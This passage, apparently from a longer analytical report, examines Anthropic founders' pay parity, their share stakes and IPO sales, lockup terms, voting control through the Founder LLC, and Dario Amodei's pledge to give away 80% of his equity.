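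The Anthropic directors who could change the equal-pay rule are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. 张 reports that both will oversee executive pay after the IPO. Narasimhan bought about $10 million of Anthropic stock within weeks of joining the board, and Razavi's firm has invested $777 million since 2023. Each new stock award reduces existing investors' share of the company, so both directors have a financial reason to question equal awards for unequal jobs.

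Outside shareholders will have little influence. American public companies must hold regular votes on executive pay, but these are only advisory, and the founders' 50.1% should be enough to win them. As long as all seven stay and want equal pay, they will probably keep it. The rule is more likely to end when one of them moves to a smaller role, or when Anthropic hires an outside chief executive who expects the market rate.

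### Job levels and Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta made very large pay offers to AI researchers at rival companies. Amodei told the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that Anthropic would not match them. The company assigns each new employee a level and does not negotiate it, "because we think it's unfair". He wrote to all staff that Anthropic would not compromise its "principles of fairness" to respond to individual offers.

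Amodei argued that getting an offer from Mark Zuckerberg is partly luck. If Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard and hits your name", he said, you should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He also thought that panicked counteroffers would damage the company's culture more than losing some people would. He said Meta hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies. Fortune (2025) counted at least seven people who had left OpenAI for Meta, but Amodei gave no number for Anthropic.

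Founder parity partly follows this principle. Under both rules, people can't raise their pay by bargaining or getting an offer elsewhere. But the level system pays people equally only within a level, and it would probably place the chief executive above the head of a research team. Anthropic instead treats being a founder as its own level, which depends on what someone did in 2021 rather than on their present job.

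### Benjamin Mann

Who counts as a founder therefore matters. Benjamin Mann helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with the group that started Anthropic, and has been at the company since its founding. He now leads Anthropic Labs, its experimental arm, with Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram. Yet Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that a footnote in the S-1 describes him only as "often referred to as a co-founder", and that the word "co-founder" elsewhere in the prospectus does not include him.

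Mann therefore has no vote in the Founder LLC, and the promise of equal compensation does not cover him. Anthropic has not disclosed his pay or his stake.

Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether Ben Mann is a co-founder. Less than two weeks before the public filing, it called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened its Singapore office. After the filing, a spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that this was still a fair description and that his role had not changed. But Amodei had spoken of seven co-founders at an event in 2024, and a company video that December also featured seven. Mann was therefore probably never part of the equal split, rather than removed from the group for the IPO. Neither he nor the company has explained why.

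## Annual pay, ownership and the pledge to give 80% away

At the IPO price, Dario Amodei's shares in Anthropic were worth about $20 billion, more than 1,100 times his reported pay for 2025. He has built up that wealth since 2021, and probably received nearly all of the shares for founding the company. He has pledged to give 80% of them away.

### The 240.6 million shares

Anthropic's filing lists 240,637,980 shares for Amodei as of September 30, 2026, about 1.4% of the company by Lichtenberg's estimate. The count has three parts:

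- 237,813,080 shares that he holds directly or through trusts.
- 2,185,400 options that he can already exercise.
- 639,500 RSUs that vest within 60 days.

The options and RSUs make up only 1.2% of the total, so the awards of the last two years have hardly changed his stake. The count omits perhaps four million RSUs that vest later, and it treats each option as a full share although he has to pay to exercise it. Neither makes much difference to a stake this large.

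| Founder | Shares on September 30 | Value at $58.90 (last private round) | Value at $83 (IPO) | Value at $121 (December 3), after IPO sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | 244,173,040 | $14.4 billion | $20.3 billion | $29.1 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242,882,420 | $14.3 billion | $20.2 billion | $29.0 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242,351,170 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion | $28.9 billion |
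| Jack Clark | 242,271,840 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion | $28.9 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241,408,940 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 240,637,980 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion | $28.7 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 231,809,780 | $13.7 billion | $19.2 billion | $27.6 billion |

The last column leaves out the roughly 3.4 million shares that each founder sold in the IPO. Amodei now has about 237.3 million shares, or roughly 1.3% of the company, which has since issued many new shares. His shares were worth $27.2 billion at the price on the morning of December 4, $114.44.

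### Pay compared with wealth

Dividing Amodei's reported pay by his shares shows how far the price must rise to add the same amount to his wealth:

$17,958,298 ÷ 240,637,980 = $0.0746

A rise of about 7.5 cents a share, or 0.06% at $121 a share, adds as much to the value of Amodei's stake as his whole reported pay for 2025. The sudden drop in the share price that 每日经济新闻 reported on the morning of December 4 cut the value of his stake by $2.3 billion, or almost 130 years of pay at the 2025 rate.

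The gap was much smaller when Anthropic's board approved the 2025 awards. At the March 2025 valuation, the same number of shares was worth roughly $900 million, and his 2025 pay was about 2% of that.

Courtney Yu says in the Reuters story on KSL that founders can "live off the wealth of the equity they already own". That is clearly true of Amodei now, but it was less true in 2025, when Anthropic was private and he could raise money from his shares only if the company allowed a sale and someone wanted to buy. He sold some in April 2026, but none of the coverage mentions a sale in 2025, so his $654,167 salary may have been most of the cash he had to live on that year.

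His wealth also makes new stock a weaker reason to stay at Anthropic. The 2026 awards are worth about half a billion dollars at recent prices, which is less than 2% of what he already owns and would keep if he left.

### Founders' stakes at other IPOs

Yu also expected Amodei and the other six founders to get a smaller share of the wealth from the IPO than the heads of other big technology companies, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *Anthropic CEO去年收入1800万美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story. As a percentage, Amodei's share is far smaller:

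| Founder | Company and year of IPO | Approximate stake | Approximate value at the IPO price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon, 1997 | 41% | $180 million |
| Larry Page | Google, 2004 | 15% | $3.3 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook, 2012 | 28% before the offering | $19 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, 2026 | 1.4% before the offering | $20 billion |

Zuckerberg's percentage stake in Facebook was about 20 times Amodei's in Anthropic. Much of that gap, but not all of it, is because Anthropic has seven founders. Together they own about 10% of the company, about a third of the percentage Zuckerberg held of Facebook.

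The rest of the gap comes from the cost of building AI. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and each round gave investors a larger part of the company. Amazon's and Google's stakes alone were worth about $316 billion the day after trading began, more than twice the seven founders' combined holdings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

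In dollars, though, Amodei's stake was worth about as much as Zuckerberg's, before adjusting for inflation. Facebook went public at a valuation of $104 billion and Anthropic at about 14 times that, which makes up for most of the difference between the two men's ownership percentages.

### Wealth on paper and money in hand

Amodei's billions are mostly on paper, because he could not sell all 237 million of his shares at the latest price. The seven founders still have about 1.66 billion shares, more than the 1.127 billion that investors bought in the IPO. If the founders tried to sell them all quickly, the price would fall sharply.

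In the offering, Amodei sold 1.4% of his stake for $280.4 million, over 15 times his reported pay for 2025. He and the other six founders each sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). After the banks' discount, each founder received about $279 million before tax, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026).

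At $74, the middle of the range that Anthropic first gave investors, each founder's 3,378,378 shares would have brought in almost exactly $250 million, so the founders probably chose that sum and calculated the number of shares from it. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, Anthropic planned to sell 801 million shares of its own. Demand was strong and the company sold 956 million, but the founders' total stayed at 23,648,646. Because the final price was above $74, each founder still earned an extra $30 million, considerably more than Amodei's pay for 2025.

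Founders normally pay almost nothing for their original shares, so nearly the whole sale price is a taxable gain. For a California resident in the top bracket, federal and state taxes on such a gain come to about 37%, which would leave Amodei with roughly $175 million from the sale. RSUs are taxed as wages when they vest, and tax can take about half of their value.

#### Limits on selling

Amodei can't sell the rest yet. Before an IPO, insiders normally sign a lockup, a promise to the banks not to sell for a set period, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days from November 18, longer than anyone else's. It could end a little earlier, once Anthropic has published its third-quarter results for 2027.

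According to Novaknown, the founders can sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the debut, which would be in mid-May 2027. For Amodei, that is about 69 million shares, worth $8.3 billion at $121 a share. Employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

Even after the lockup, insider trading law will limit when Amodei can sell, because a chief executive often knows things that other investors don't. Many executives therefore arrange their sales months in advance.

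#### Criticism of the IPO sales

The founders' sales drew criticism when the share price fell below $83 in the week after the IPO. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, wrote that small investors had to watch the stock languish while the founders got "obscenely rich". But the founders agreed to the price before trading began and had announced the sale more than a week earlier, so they were not reacting to the fall. By December 3, the shares each founder had sold for $280 million were worth about $409 million.

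Novaknown argues more convincingly that most of the public never had a chance to buy at $83. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, and people who bought at the first public trade paid $111.50. But the extra $28.50 a share went to whoever sold in that trade, and the lockup barred the founders from selling.

### The pledge to give away 80%

Amodei announced the founders' pledge in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

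The S-1 repeats each founder's pledge to give 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes, but describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They may use charities, private foundations or other vehicles.

At the IPO price of $83 a share, the seven stakes were worth about $140 billion, and 80% of that is the $112 billion the Associated Press reported, according to Canelakes. Amodei's part of the pledge is about 193 million shares, worth $16 billion at the IPO price and $23 billion at $121 a share. If he gives all of those shares away, he will still have about $4 billion at the IPO price, more than 200 times his reported pay for 2025.

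When Amodei made the pledge in his essay, 80% of his shares were worth a little over $2 billion at Anthropic's latest valuation, set in its September 2025 funding round. Keeping the pledge now means giving away about ten times as much.

The wording also leaves unclear when to measure the 80% and whether it includes cash from shares already sold. This matters little for the IPO sale, but it would matter a lot if a founder sold half of a stake before giving anything away.

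#### Shares in donor-advised funds

The ownership table lists another 4.6 million shares under Amodei's name that are not included in the 240.6 million. They are in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. A donor permanently gives money or stock to the fund, usually gets an immediate tax deduction, and later recommends which causes the fund should support. The shares were worth about $380 million at the IPO price. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei no longer owns them but still votes them under agreements with the funds.

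These shares may not be a first installment of the pledge. Dina describes them as shares that other people give to two charity funds and that Amodei has the right to vote. If that is right, they are not evidence of his own giving. Even if he donated them himself, they are only about 2% of what he has promised, and donor-advised funds have no deadline for passing money on to working charities.

#### Whether he will keep the promise

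Most pledges of this kind have no legal force. The best known is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates started in 2010 to persuade billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth. In a 2025 review, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that only one couple among the original American signers still living had done so. Many of the others had gained wealth faster than they gave it away. The same could easily happen to Anthropic's founders.

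Amodei was interested in charity long before he was wealthy. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story, describes a car trip that he and Jared Kaplan took as doctoral students. According to Kaplan, they spent it discussing which causes "could do the most good". Kaplan later joked about how much "largesse" the two students had to hand out.

There is little evidence so far on whether the founders will keep their pledge, because the lockup covers most of their shares. Their actions after May 2027 will be much better evidence.

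### Keeping control while giving stock away

A founder who gives away stock normally loses votes. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, but a share generally drops to one vote when he transfers it. Founders who want to stay in control therefore have a reason to put off large gifts.

The Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single Class F share, however few ordinary shares the founders keep. If all the other shares together have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. It carries no right to dividends or to money from a sale of the company, so it adds nothing to the $20 billion.

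Sataua explains that a founder retains a vote in the LLC by keeping at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the IPO. For Amodei, that is fewer than five million shares. He could fulfill his pledge, give away most of what remained, and still have the same say over the Class F share.

The founders' Class F share carries no vote on the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who make up a majority of the board. Mowshowitz still concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If enough founders leave, the trust takes over.

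Critics could fairly object that the founders keep their power while giving away money. The arrangement also removes a common excuse for delay, since none of the founders can argue that giving now would mean losing control of the company.

### Whether the pledge should affect how we judge the pay

The case for taking the pledge into account is that Amodei may keep little of his stock. Giving away 80% of his 2025 awards would mean donating about $10.6 million at their grant-date value. That would leave him with $7.3 million of his reported pay, or about $4.6 million without security costs. People who object to executive pay because it makes a few people very rich would then have less reason to object to Amodei's. The same applies to the awards' current value of $335 million, most of which would go to charity.

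The case against counting the pledge when judging Amodei's pay is that it doesn't change what Anthropic paid. The awards cost other shareholders the same whether he spends the money on himself or gives it away, and he decides which causes benefit. If a worker gave away half of a salary, we would normally credit the worker for the gift without treating the salary as smaller.

If Amodei sold $16 billion of stock at the IPO price, he would keep about $10 billion after tax. People who donate shares directly don't pay tax on their rise in value, so the pledge costs him roughly $10 billion, before any deduction for the gift. The public gives up the other $6 billion or so in lost tax and has no say in where the money goes.

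The pledge weakens the main reason for the awards, which is to keep Amodei at Anthropic. If he intends to give away 80% of any new stock, it adds much less to his personal wealth and should give him less reason to stay, unless he values giving the money to his causes as much as keeping it. In that case, the awards work partly as company donations to causes he chooses, which Anthropic could make itself.

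Amodei's pledge is a revocable promise about future gifts, so it is relevant to judging what he does with his fortune, but not to judging whether Anthropic paid him too much or too little in 2025.
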